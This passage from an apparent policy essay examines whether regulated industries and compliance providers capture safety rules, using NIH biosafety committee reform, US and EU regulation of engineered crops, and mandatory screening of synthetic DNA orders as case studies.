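People at two institutions that run their own committees saw less need for review. Participants from the University of Chicago told NIH that low-risk trials should not require it. According to NIH, committee members at Houston Methodist, a hospital that conducts many gene-therapy trials, said that trials with little or no biosafety risk might not need review by the full committee.

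Chicago, Houston Methodist and Sabai all do the same kind of review, but only Sabai sells it, and only Sabai's staff warned against doing less. This is close to a controlled comparison, except that their experience also differs. Chicago and Houston Methodist have specialists on site, while commercial committees deal with clinics that may never have handled a modified virus. Sabai's point about the FDA also deserves an answer, whoever makes it, because a trial can be safe for the patient and still expose the pharmacist who mixes the product.

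The other companies also wanted some changes that would make compliance easier. NIH reported that staff at WCG Clinical, which mainly serves small clinics, surgical centres and doctors' offices, supported delegated review because it would reduce the burden, though they also supported a wider scope. According to NIH, Advarra's staff shared Sabai's concern about gaps and small sites, but also wanted NIH to make it quicker to register a trial site. Faster registration would help a company that registers many sites, as well as its clients. A firm that sells compliance services can profit from a rule that is easy to follow, as long as the rule still requires someone to buy those services.

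ABSA's members disagreed about whether committees should review these trials. One wanted to abolish committee review because the FDA already "takes care of everything". Another wanted to keep it for early trials, when little safety information is available and companies and committees do not always agree on the precautions that staff need. ABSA itself listed standard protocols for CAR-T, a cancer treatment that uses modified immune cells, as suitable for delegated review.

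### The draft of August 2026

NIH published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It would extend the rules to unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), and would stop covering genetically modified plants. Committees could delegate review of several kinds of lower-risk work. They would have to approve a gene-therapy trial only if the product required riskier handling or could spread from the patient, replicate or insert itself into the patient's DNA (NIH 2026).

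The biosafety profession would therefore get much of what it asked for, both the wider scope and the lighter procedures. Despite Sabai's warning, the companies that sell reviews would lose some of the trials that now need review. They might gain other work from the wider scope, but most of the newly covered work is laboratory research at institutions that already have committees.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would not guarantee many jobs either. It would require a biosafety officer on the committee only at institutions that work at the two highest containment levels or with gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a population). A profession that had captured the process would presumably have won a requirement for one at every institution. However, NIH says it wants to strengthen the committees and make them more like the committees that oversee human and animal research.

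Advocates of openness would gain as well. Institutions must already publish committee meeting minutes, and the draft would make them publish every incident report too, including reports of minor incidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH.

### Pathogens that are still dangerous

The fear about E. coli K-12 turned out to be mistaken, but the danger of anthrax is not in dispute. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. Congress expanded it in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Laboratories had previously needed to register only to transfer listed agents, but the new law made them register to possess them. It also required the government to review the list at least every two years.

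A regular review lets opponents challenge a listing even if the public has lost interest. It is much less drastic than the expiry date that ended the chemical programme, because a pathogen stays on the list unless officials remove it. The review also gives organised professionals a regular chance to be heard. ABSA International's *Position Statements, Reviews & Comments* lists letters on the reviews of 2010, 2016 and 2024. The Select Agent Program uses the NIH Guidelines as one source of guidance, so changes to them may also affect public health laboratories that do no research for NIH, as a contributor to APHL's *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative* points out.

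ABSA mostly does not want lighter rules for these pathogens. In its letter to NIH, it proposed keeping full committee review for listed agents and relaxing it only for quantities of toxin small enough to be exempt already. One member who had worked with both registered and unregistered laboratories said that the registered ones were safer because federal inspectors visited them. This is one person's impression, but it bears on whether the rule works.

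The government has recently begun to ban some research rather than only supervise it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, and in July 2026 the White House issued a policy under it. The policy bans a category of research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). NIH has kept on hold projects that might fall under the gain-of-function ban while it works out the details.

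A ban is of little use to a compliance industry, because banned experiments don't need review. People who make their living from reviews should prefer research that is permitted and closely supervised. On an earlier policy, the professionals who administer the rules did side with the researchers who would have to comply. In March 2025 ABSA, the American Society for Microbiology and COGR, an association of research universities, sent NIH a joint letter asking for a meeting about how it would carry out a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. No campaign group signed the letter. The executive order replaced the policy before it took effect.

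*Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* takes a similar position on rules for particular DNA sequences, including rules that would add DNA screening to officers' duties. Complicated rules would presumably bring a consultancy more business, yet the article argues that broad ones would use up scarce staff time on harmless material. It also calls for federal investment in biosafety, which might benefit its authors' employers, but it recommends that the government pay for the rules it makes and make fewer pointless ones.

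### Accidents, and the missing figures

Laboratory accidents happen even under the strictest rules. In 2014 ABSA wrote to Congress about an anthrax incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of the two agencies that run the Select Agent Program. Such accidents make it hard to dismiss biosafety officers' concern as a way of protecting their jobs, but they do not show how many more accidents there would be with fewer reviews.

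To find that out, researchers would need to know how often laboratory accidents happen under different rules. One ABSA member called the existing safety data "dispersed and unpublished" and wanted them collected nationally before anyone reduced oversight. Another wanted to know whether institutions were under-reporting incidents. Participants in two of NIH's meetings said anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward. NIH's draft would set up an independent national centre to analyse accidents and near misses.

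The 1981 exemption of *E. coli* K-12 served as a test of the strict rules on the strain. Laboratories kept using it, and the epidemic people had feared in the 1970s never came. This is good evidence that the rules had been unnecessary, but testing the rules on anthrax the same way would be too dangerous.

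## Genetically modified crops: when large companies wanted regulation

By the mid-1980s the National Institutes of Health had relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, and large chemical and seed companies were trying to put new genes into crops. Monsanto, the leader in the field, asked the US government to regulate these crops before it had any to sell. A generation later the industry favoured looser rules. The case therefore shows what can happen to a rule after the incumbents who wanted it change their minds.

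### How an engineered crop wins approval

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under laws they already enforced. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, including any that a plant makes itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food.

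USDA had no law about genetic engineering, so its plant health service, APHIS, used laws against plant pests. Its rules, which date from 1987, cover an engineered plant if it contains DNA from a plant pest or if officials have reason to think it could be one. Many early crops met this test because their developers had used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry the new genes.

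A company needs a permit to plant a regulated genetically modified crop outdoors or ship it to another state, though in simpler cases it only has to notify APHIS. To be freed from these controls, the company must petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the plant is no more likely than its unmodified counterpart to harm other plants. APHIS invites public comments, and if it decides that the plant is not a pest, it must stop regulating it. In November 2026, for example, APHIS asked for comments on a maize from Pioneer Hi-Bred that makes a protein against certain caterpillars. In its draft assessment, APHIS found no increased pest risk (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

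### Monsanto at the White House

Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) reported in The New York Times that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986. One of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled that the company had no products yet but "bugged him for regulation". The framework already existed, so the visit cannot have produced it, but Monsanto had been lobbying for some time and APHIS had yet to issue its rules.

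The Reagan administration preferred deregulation, and some agency heads resisted regulating genetically modified crops. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should help regulate field tests at all. Monsanto's executives overcame this resistance at a meeting only by raising the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that contain their own pesticides, according to people who were there.

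The executives said they were confident that the food was safe but feared that nervous consumers would reject it and ruin a multibillion-dollar investment. A draft company strategy from October 1986 supports their account. It listed the main obstacles as environmental groups, opportunistic politicians and reporters who knew little about the subject, and proposed inviting critics to "serve as regular advisers to Monsanto". The newspaper did not report competitors among the obstacles.

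Henry Miller, who was responsible for biotechnology at the FDA until 1994, and Gregory Conko, of a free-market think tank, add another motive. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, they argue that Monsanto, Pioneer Hi-Bred and Ciba-Geigy hoped unnecessary regulation would look like a government stamp of approval, and knew that its time and expense would keep out smaller competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biotech Woes…and the Culprits* is more cautious, calling the barrier to entry "at least part" of the motive. The blog Ag Economist (2010) lists a 2003 article by the pair titled "Bootleggers and Biotechs". In this version, the companies are the bootleggers, and the Baptists are the campaigners against genetic engineering whom the companies hoped to placate.

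The evidence that Monsanto wanted regulation as a barrier to rivals is thinner than the evidence that it feared consumers. Monsanto also changed course in the early 1990s, when new managers under Robert Shapiro decided that science had settled the question of safety and that regulation was an obstacle. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy that let companies sell modified foods without government approval and did not require them to label these foods. A company that valued regulation mainly as a barrier would be unlikely to push for removing part of it before its rivals had reached the market. Miller and Conko could answer that the USDA and EPA rules remained and still required costly trials.

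The best reply to them is that public trust was worth the cost of regulation. Some FDA scientists had objected to the 1992 policy. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that the industry had no data to support its claim that new genes caused no worrying side effects. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin later said that mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder for him to mobilise opposition. The handful of non-profit groups that had lobbied with him in 1992 grew to 54. Rifkin had opposed biotechnology for more than a decade by then, and Europeans might have rejected the food anyway. But an article from the Environmental Law Institute also credits the framework with helping farmers and food companies to adopt the technology widely. If that is right, Monsanto could have gained from regulation without any harm to its rivals.

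But regulation did not always reassure people. In 1987 another company tested bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. EPA guidelines classed frost as a pest and the bacteria as a pesticide, so the workers who sprayed the bacteria wore protective suits and respirators. Photographs of these workers alarmed people around the world.

Other critics thought the companies had asked for too little. The Los Angeles Times (1999) quoted the journalist Bill Lambrecht, who argued that a framework without new legislation kept the subject out of Congress, where the public could have voiced its concerns.

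### What approval costs

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on approval. Phillips and Williams (2023) suggest in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* that companies see their skill at getting approval as an asset that competitors might copy. This fits Miller and Conko's argument, regardless of what Monsanto intended in 1986.

The best-known independent estimate is by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, who examined applications for modified maize in 2007. According to Phillips and Williams, they put the cost of US approval at $6.8 million to $14.8 million for maize that resists insects, and $5.9 million to $13.9 million for maize that tolerates weedkiller. ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes crop biotechnology, explains in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007) that the range is wide partly because companies had different expectations of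 how many trials and tests would satisfy regulators. The ranges for other countries are almost identical, presumably because a company can submit many of the same tests everywhere. Adding the countries' costs together would therefore count those tests several times.

A 2011 survey of six multinationals put the cost of approval at $35.1 million per trait, about a quarter of the $136 million the companies said they spent taking a trait from discovery to market. The approval cost covered permission to grow the crop in two countries and import it into at least five.

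In a second survey, in 2022, the total cost had fallen by $21 million but the average time to market had risen from 13.1 years to 16.5, according to AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*. The trade news site AgroPages reported that regulation accounted for 37.6% of the cost and 51.1% of the time, which implies about $43 million and more than eight years. These are the companies' own figures, and companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs.

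Approval can be much cheaper. Two non-profit projects estimated that they could develop a blight-resistant potato, get it approved and deliver it to farmers in one developing country for $1.3 million to $1.5 million, according to ISAAA's *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* (2016).

Delay may matter more than fees and tests. Phillips and Williams cite a study of crops in the Philippines in which quadrupling the direct cost of approval reduced a crop's expected net benefits by 1% to 7%, while a one-year delay reduced them by 12% to 36%. A company with other products to sell can more easily wait a year than a start-up spending its investors' money.

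### Why so few companies sell engineered seed

The six companies in the 2011 survey have since become four, because Bayer bought Monsanto, and Dow and DuPont combined their farm businesses as Corteva. Public laboratories brought only a few engineered crops to market in the early years, including a flax from the University of Saskatchewan and a papaya from USDA. In 2019, canola, cotton, maize and soybeans covered more than 98% of the world's land planted with engineered crops.

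Approval costs help to explain this because they do not fall when a crop is planted on less land. Phillips and Williams assume, for illustration, that a developer earns $10 a year from each hectare. At that rate, a company would recover $35 million in about four months from 10 million hectares, but in 70 years from 50,000. Such costs favour big crops more directly than they favour big companies. But *Issues in Biotechnology Regulation and Its Effects on Industrial Structure* argues that the rising cost and risk of developing a crop, getting it approved and marketing it forced small companies to merge or leave the business. Approval is only one of those three burdens. In the 2011 survey, three-quarters of the cost arose outside the approval stages, although some of the earlier research also supplied evidence for regulators.

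Patents also encouraged mergers, because a new crop may need genes, laboratory methods and seed varieties that belong to several owners, and buying the owners can be easier than negotiating with each. Moss (2009), in a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, describes how separate biotechnology and seed businesses combined into integrated "platforms", of which Monsanto's was dominant. The institute's donors included DuPont, a competitor of Monsanto, but the mergers are not in dispute.

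Consumer rejection explains which engineered crops exist better than it explains which companies sell them. In 2000, traces of StarLink, an engineered maize that regulators had not approved for food, were found in many foods. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals* reports that no harm to health was documented, but that recalls and trade disruptions cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. Frito-Lay and Gerber said they would avoid certain engineered ingredients. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues conclude that resistance to the technology led to rules that have mostly limited it to animal feed and fibre. A small company with an engineered vegetable might therefore fail even if approval were free.

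These causes strengthen one another, so it is hard to separate their effects. Approval costs probably made the market more concentrated, but patents and mergers could have produced a few dominant companies even without those costs.

### The 2020 relaxation and the lawsuit

By 2020 experts had little reason to think genetic engineering was dangerous in itself. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that food from engineered crops was less safe than other food. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) adds that decades of reviews have not revealed a "distinct set of risks" from engineered plants.

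APHIS proposed new rules in January 2017, then replaced them with a 2019 proposal that the industry considered more favourable, according to Daily Intake's *USDA's APHIS Finalizes a Plant Pest Protection Rule* (2020). The final version, the SECURE rule, exempted certain plants that breeders could have produced by conventional methods. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, or ask APHIS to confirm it. Other plants went through a quicker review, which USDA said took about 41 days on average.

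Small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of the applicants, as one would expect if the old process had kept them out. But new gene-editing methods had also made it easier to modify plants, so the change in the rules may not be the only reason.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered plants would now "escape any oversight". The maize growers' association welcomed the new rule and wanted more streamlining. The grain and feed trade thought the rule too broad and too opaque, and feared it would disrupt exports. Grain traders gain nothing when a seed company's rivals pay more for approval, but they need foreign buyers to trust their shipments, so they had a financial reason to want effective oversight.

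The National Family Farm Coalition and other advocacy groups sued over the SECURE rule. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make and justify their rules. The court struck down the SECURE rule from then on, which restored the old rules. Because the case was about how the agency had acted, the groups did not need to prove that the exempt plants were dangerous.

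USDA is again trying to loosen its rules. Developers currently have to petition for each new "transformation event" (a separate insertion of DNA), even if APHIS has already cleared the same product. In February 2026, APHIS outlined a rule that would end these repeat reviews and ease requirements for products that the EPA already regulates. The White House received the rule for review in June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). In May, USDA also asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones, and whether its rules disproportionately burden small developers.

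Some small developers manage under the old process. The company Mozza has petitioned to deregulate a soybean that makes milk proteins (Aidala, *USDA Seeks Public Comment on Petition to Deregulate MF1786-1 Soybean*, 2026). In August APHIS cleared a blight-tolerant American chestnut (Bergeson, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026) developed by a state university college in New York (ISAAA, *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance*, 2026).

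### Europe's law on gene-edited plants

On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law relaxing EU rules on plants made with "new genomic techniques", which mostly means gene editing. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes the law's two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants as conventional. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

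At Parliament's request, the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides. These two traits account for nearly all the engineered crops that farmers grow worldwide, so the strict rules still apply to the products on which the large companies built their business, and would also apply to any competing products from newcomers.

Seed and biotechnology companies praised the law (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*). A coalition of 30 European farm and food organisations welcomed it (ISAAA, 2026, *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*). An executive of Inari, a younger gene-editing company, also welcomed it (Safarian, 2026, *The European Union’s new rule signals a new era for agriculture*).

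News.at's *EU-Parlament stimmt über Lockerungen für Neue Gentechnik ab* (2026) reported that opponents of genetic engineering rejected the relaxation. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect "farmers, consumers and breeders". Environmental groups and organic growers' associations had campaigned against looser rules for years. Organic growers also have a commercial interest, because their customers pay extra for food produced without genetic engineering, which will be harder to guarantee when the law treats some edited crops as conventional. They are better candidates for the bootlegger's role in this dispute than the seed companies, but they lost even with moral advocates on their side.

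### Why the companies changed sides

By 2026, established firms had clearly gone from supporting regulation to opposing it in Europe, and the industry's preference for the 2019 proposal suggests the same in the United States. Monsanto had turned against part of the regulation as early as 1992. This fits poorly with a theory in which incumbents who gain from a rule go on to defend it.

One likely reason is that a seed company has to pay for approval each time it develops a new trait, and its main competitors are other large companies that can afford to do the same. The liquor stores near dry counties in Arkansas, by contrast, paid nothing for the ban on their rivals. Seed companies may once have met the profit condition from the theory of raising rivals' costs, then stopped meeting it as approvals became slower. Patents may also have made the barrier less necessary. The EU law allows patents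 on edited plants, with safeguards for farmers' access.

These companies resisted less than Tullock's transitional gains trap would predict, given that they had spent tens of millions of dollars on each approval and newcomers would avoid that expense. But the exemptions in both places were mainly for plants that conventional breeding could have produced, so they did not let rivals copy the older products without paying for approval. The rule APHIS now plans could even favour incumbents, because companies with cleared products would skip the most repeat reviews.

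Yandle's claim that a rule needs both bootleggers and Baptists fits this case poorly. The American rule survived a serious attempt to relax it, after the assessed threat had fallen, because advocates went to court without the large companies. In Europe, similar advocates faced a vote in parliament instead and lost despite the support of organic growers.

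## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some of the largest companies that make synthetic DNA are now asking Congress to regulate them, as Monsanto asked for rules on engineered crops in the 1980s. A researcher sends one of these companies a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Before filling an order, a supplier that screens checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Software does most of the comparing, and a specialist reviews the matches. If the customer cannot explain a worrying order, the supplier refuses it and may tell the FBI.

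Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily and want a law that requires all suppliers to do so. Unlike the fear of recombinant DNA, the fear behind this rule has grown in recent years, mostly because of AI. We therefore cannot learn from this case whether the rule would outlive its danger, only who might defend it if the danger shrank.

### From a voluntary protocol to a condition of funding

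In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. A few suppliers soon began screening orders, and in 2006 seven of them formed a consortium. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), the founders wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. They disliked a 2004 smallpox law worded so broadly that a supplier might accidentally help commit a serious crime.

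Three years later, suppliers disagreed about how thorough screening should be. A group of German firms had drafted a code that required experts to examine matches by hand, which was expensive while the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the two companies dropped it within months after criticism. In November 2009, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol, much like the German code, required expert review.

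Two of the biggest companies first tried to make the standard cheap to meet, although an expensive one would have been harder for small rivals. This is only weak evidence about their motives, because the standard was voluntary and rivals could avoid its cost by ignoring it.

The government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary, and some in the industry thought it was laxer than what they already did. A 2021 Maryland bill would have certified suppliers and fined those without a certificate. The state's technology industry association opposed it because, like the chemical companies, it didn't want a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors withdrew the bill.

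In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded scientists, starting in April 2025, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they were screening orders. President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed by 15 months.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

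The replacement, a White House policy called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. It gives a central role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its main duties, as described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, are these:

| Who | Duty under NSTM-6 |
|---|---|
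| Recipients of federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Suppliers | Put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a verified screener; verify customers; report concerns they cannot resolve; keep records for at least eight years |
| Screeners | Pass NIST's verification and report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
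| Makers of benchtop synthesisers | Build machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
| NIST | Write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test screeners and suppliers with mock orders |

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance. NSTM-6 adds outside tests and penalties. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people who take federal money.

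The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it binds only people who receive federal funds. Private companies and privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy requires a review at least every four years, and a future president could change it at any time.

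Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but he worried about people splitting an order among several suppliers and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories can keep using the benchtop machines they already own.

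### Suppliers, screeners and campaigners

The suppliers are both payers and incumbents. Roughly 200 suppliers worldwide make gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report written by Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, and published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Four companies, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), Twist Bioscience, GenScript and Thermo Fisher, control much of the bulk market, while dozens of smaller ones make DNA that is unusually long or hard to make.

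The compliance industry consists of companies that sell screening. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) identify three established ones, Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN. Aclid describes its product as "an end-to-end solution for gene synthesis compliance" on a list of tools kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It has the most at stake, since the other two are, or belong to, large research contractors with plenty of other business. Training may become another source of income. Epstein and colleagues report that respondents to the government's 2020 request for comments complained of a shortage of experts who could judge flagged orders and suggested that the government pay to train more.

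Companies that sell DNA screening compete with charities that give the same kind of product away. This is unusual for a compliance industry; large companies like Microsoft, for example, can't get their accounts audited for free. SecureDNA, which grew out of a project at MIT, offers free automated screening, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism, which anyone can download and run. The rule's advocates are therefore competing with the companies that might profit from it.

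The advocates are a small group, and many of them know each other. Sentinel estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and it wants five times as many. In November it announced that it had hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building IBBIS's tool. Sentinel's co-founder Joshua Monrad also advises the OpenAI Foundation, according to Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad*. These people earn salaries from the cause, so they are harder to classify as Baptists or bootleggers than the churches of Arkansas were. But a biosecurity researcher who loses a job in DNA screening can probably find one working on another danger, and Sentinel has already started a second programme on other parts of the biological supply chain.

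Spending on compliance is still small. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that the American market for DNA synthesis was worth $1.6 billion in 2024. If suppliers spent 3% of that on screening, which is only a guess, the total would be $48 million a year, about an eighth of the audit fees that the SEC's 2026 proposal puts at risk. Much of it would pay for the suppliers' own staff. In the same estimate, the market reaches $9.3 billion by 2034, when 3% would be almost $280 million.

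### The bill and the open letter

Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 31 August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has become law. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

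S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States, so a Chinese supplier with American customers would have to comply. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year. Suppliers would face audits and surprise test orders, and companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The bill would also set up a way to detect an order split among several suppliers, the gap that worries Esvelt.

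Both kinds of paid interest endorsed the bill. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists as endorsers Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms for other companies, along with Aclid. It also lists a congressional commission on biotechnology and a research consortium. NTI endorsed the bill separately, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works mainly on AI (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it.

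The open letter that followed on 3 June had a much wider range of supporters. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session. They also suggested that states consider their own requirements, provided these followed federal and industry guidelines.

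The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did Meta's chief AI officer. Other signatories include the heads of Twist and of Ansa Biotechnologies, a smaller supplier, Aclid's founder, Kevin Flyangolts, the founders of Sentinel Bio, and the president of NTI. The only signatory from IDT was a scientist. The industry's support is therefore broad, but GenScript and Thermo Fisher, two of the four largest suppliers, appear on neither the letter nor the bill's list of endorsers.

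The AI executives fit neither of Yandle's categories neatly. They sell no DNA, so the rule would cost their companies little and bring them no obvious income. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that the executives' own technology helped to create the threat. If a DNA supplier stops a dangerous order, nobody will blame the chatbot that helped to plan it. Requiring DNA suppliers to do the screening might also make limits on AI models seem less urgent, although that argument does not appear in the letter.

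Some signatories have no visible financial stake. Alex Tabarrok is an economist at the Mercatus Center, which usually favours less regulation, and Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist known for doubting grand claims about AI. Two founders of the campaign group Biosafety Now also signed. Support from these signatories is better evidence than Aclid's that screening is worthwhile, just as pension funds' support for section 404(b) counts for more than auditors'.

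Three weeks after the open letter, Senator Ossoff cited it in his own letter pressing the White House for action (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). NSTM-6 came out five months after the open letter, but Trump had ordered a replacement framework long before the campaign, so the policy might have appeared anyway. Endorsing a bill and signing a letter also cost almost nothing, unlike the lawsuits that liquor stores paid for in Arkansas.

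### What it costs to check a customer

The fear about capture is that screening will cost a small supplier proportionally more than a large one. BioBricks found four suppliers advertising genes in August 2026 at 7 to 15 cents per base pair (one letter of double-stranded DNA), with a median of 11 cents. At the median price, a 1,000-letter gene costs $110. As a rough comparison, checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with the help of AI in a study cited in Sentinel's report.

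Suppose a large supplier takes on 20,000 new customers a year and a small one takes on 500. An AI-assisted system costs each of them $50,000 a year to run, plus $1.18 per check. The two customer counts and the $50,000 are invented.

| | Large supplier | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks, per year | $280,800 | $7,020 |
| AI-assisted checks, per year | $73,600 | $50,590 |
| Cheaper method, per customer | $3.68 (AI) | $14.04 (human) |
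| Share of a first order of $110 | 3.3% | 12.8% |

The small supplier has too few customers to justify the system and pays almost four times as much for each check. In a business with thin margins, a difference of more than nine percentage points could determine which suppliers stay in business.

In practice the difference is probably much smaller. A supplier does not have to repeat the full check for every order from the same customer, so if each customer places ten such orders, the shares fall to 0.3% and 1.3%. Small suppliers also tend to sell more expensive DNA. On the price list in Twist Bioscience's *The Power of Silicon-based DNA Synthesis*, the longest genes cost 18 cents per letter, so a 4,000-letter gene costs $720, and a human check would cost only 2% of that. The small supplier also does not have to build anything itself. If a screening company offered AI-assisted checks at $3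 each, the small supplier would pay less per customer than the large one.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the specialist who reviews flagged sequences, which Hovde and colleagues consider high compared with that of the software. It also leaves out the cost of certification under NSTM-6. If certification costs about the same for every supplier, it will burden small suppliers most, and the free tools will not reduce that burden.

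### A level playing field, or fewer rivals?

Suppliers that screen orders say they want a level playing field, and they have a real grievance. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, falling DNA prices and rising wages have made it harder for them to compete with suppliers that do not screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that they pay for screening while society as a whole benefits.

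But a company that wanted fewer rivals would ask for the same law. Twist already screens, so a mandate would add little to its costs, and it would keep almost all of any price increase as profit. Prices would probably rise only modestly, though. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of orders go unscreened, so the suppliers whose costs would rise most have only about a fifth of the market.

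The two motives should lead to different requests about the details. A company that only wanted equal treatment would be happy for its rivals to comply cheaply, while one that wanted them gone would prefer expensive certification, obstacles to free software or an exemption for established firms. S. 3741 contains no such exemption. It offers technical help to any supplier that asks, gives those that fail an audit time to fix the problem, and excuses plainly harmless products from customer checks. Twist and IDT endorsed these terms, which suggests that they mainly want equal treatment. However, the Commerce Department would write most of the costly details later, and the companies' lobbying at that stage would reveal more about their motives.

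Hovde and colleagues consider the fear of regulatory capture "largely unpersuasive". They argue that the market is too fragmented and competitive for any company or group to capture the rules, that free tools keep screening cheap, and that regulators can adapt the requirements to small companies. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill the following week, and the third is at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

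The paper's argument about fragmentation is its weakest. According to the paper itself, about four companies control much of the bulk market. Olson would have expected such a small group to organise easily, and the industry already has a trade association, whose board is chaired by Twist's head of biosecurity. The paper is more convincing in arguing that economies of scale in manufacturing have kept newcomers out of the bulk market far more than screening has, and that screening is a small part of a supplier's costs in specialised markets.

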